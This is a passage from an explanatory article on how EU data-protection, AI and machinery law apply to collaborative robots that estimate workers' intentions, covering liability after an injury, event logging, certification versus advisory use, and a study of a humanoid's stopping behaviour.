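Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, employers usually can't rely on workers' consent to monitoring, because consent has to be freely given and regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. Employers then need another legal basis and have to show that the monitoring is necessary for its purpose. That could be difficult at a bench where a pedal would do the same job without a camera.

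The AI Act already bans systems that infer workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. An employer who used a brain-signal headset to infer emotions, as Yusuf and colleagues suggested, would need to qualify for that exception. From 2 December 2027, the Act's high-risk rules will apply to AI that evaluates workers' performance or assigns them tasks based on their individual behaviour. A robot that only chooses its own next task is probably not covered, but one that also assigns steps to people according to how they work might be.

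Bajrami and colleagues expect that processing images on the device, without storing them, will become more important for acceptance. A recursive filter can work this way because it needs only its previous estimate and the newest reading. But if the system deletes everything immediately, nobody can later find out why the robot moved towards someone.

### Who answers for a wrong inference?

If the connector robot misreads a passing hand, approaches and injures the worker's wrist, the arm's manufacturer can point out that the arm did what the program commanded. The software supplier can blame the integrator, who chose the thresholds, and the integrator can blame the employer, who moved the trays after the installation. The employer may be tempted to blame the worker for reaching past the gripper.

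Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, describe a similar problem with a forklift truck whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes. No record shows the driver or a safety representative whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. Ståhl and Romani argue that those who design, make and deploy such systems should be responsible, and they criticise the wait until 2028 because standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee.

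Their concern about the gap is reasonable, but machinery is still regulated in the meantime. The machinery regulation requires a safe product, and employers have a general duty to protect workers. The EU's revised product liability directive, which covers products sold after 9 December 2026, also treats software as a product. If a case is so technically complex that an injured person would have excessive difficulty proving a defect, a court can presume one. This helps injured people claim against manufacturers and suppliers, but it doesn't settle how those companies and the employer should divide the cost.

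To divide responsibility fairly, an investigator would need the robot's estimate of the worker's intention at the time, the threshold it crossed, the hand positions it was based on and the software version. The machinery regulation requires self-evolving safety systems to record their safety-related decisions and keep the data for a year, but only so that authorities can check compliance on request. This requirement would not cover an estimator that officially has no safety function, even if its error started the chain of events.

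The robot could meet much of the need without keeping a permanent record of the worker. It could hold the last 30 seconds of hand positions and its estimates of the worker's intention, overwrite them continuously, and save them only after a contact or an emergency stop. The employer and the workers' representatives would have to agree in advance on who may read the saved data.

### Should the estimate advise or protect?

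The argument for keeping intention estimates advisory is that nobody has to prove how rarely they are wrong. Developers can improve the estimation program without having the whole safeguard approved again, provided the tests already cover every movement the program can request. Fraunhofer IFF (2025) takes a related approach with a system that monitors the workspace and is meant to keep even AI-generated robot movements safe. The AI remains uncertified, and the monitoring must be proven to work instead.

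The argument for certification is that an advisory estimate, however accurate, can't reduce the protective distance, which still has to allow for a person walking straight at the robot. Certification would also bring independent scrutiny to software that can send an arm towards a person's hand, regardless of how its provider labels it.

Intention estimation would have to be very reliable. Suppose a robot predicts 200 times an hour whether the worker will stay put, and shortens its protective distance when it predicts they will. If every error were dangerous, the robot could make at most one error in 200 million predictions to match the rate for level d. If only one error in 1,000 put someone in the arm's path, the limit would be one error in 200,000. Researchers could support that figure with 600,000 consecutive error-free predictions, or 3,000 hours of work. A company with several cells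 could collect this much data, but it would also need evidence for the one-in-1,000 figure, and a new product or layout could invalidate both figures.

For an arm on a bench, intention estimates are at present better used as advice, because the arm can stop safely without knowing people's intentions. Ding and colleagues' study shows how much harder certification becomes when a robot lacks such a simple fallback. They built a safety system around a Unitree G1, a walking humanoid that carried small cubes in a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain, an emergency stop button and a safety controller, all certified, sent the stop command by radio.

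An ordinary machine responds to a stop command by cutting its power. A walking humanoid would fall over if it did this, so it has to keep its balance, which depends on control software whose failure rate is unknown. Ding and colleagues could analyse everything up to the stop command with established methods, but could not certify what the robot did next. They do not claim that the complete system reaches any performance level.

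Stopping the robot, the uncertified part, also took the most time. It took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds, while detecting a person and sending the command took about a tenth of a second. In a total of 1.1 seconds, a person walking at 1.6 m/s would cover about 1.8 metres, more than the width of the cell. The humanoid came to a balanced stop in all 12 tests where the researchers cut the communication, but with so few tests, the true rate of falls could still be as high as 22%.

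Nobody knows how often the humanoid's balance software or the connector robot's filter fails dangerously, which leaves the same gap in both safety cases. But the humanoid needs its balance software to stop safely, whereas a bench-mounted arm can stop without an intention estimate. Ding and colleagues treated the humanoid's laser sensor, which stopped it in front of obstacles, as an extra outside their safety case because they had not established its reliability.

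A robot arm could also gain some of the benefit of certification without having its intention estimates certified. Bajrami and colleagues note that mobile robots already switch between preset protective zones as they move from station to station. They expect adapting a zone during operation to require safety-rated perception, but it may not if engineers approve each zone and its maximum speed in advance, and a safety-rated controller confirms that the robot has slowed down before switching to a smaller zone. The intention estimate would only request a switch, so a wrong estimate could slow the robot or cause extra stops but could not leave it moving too fast for its zone.
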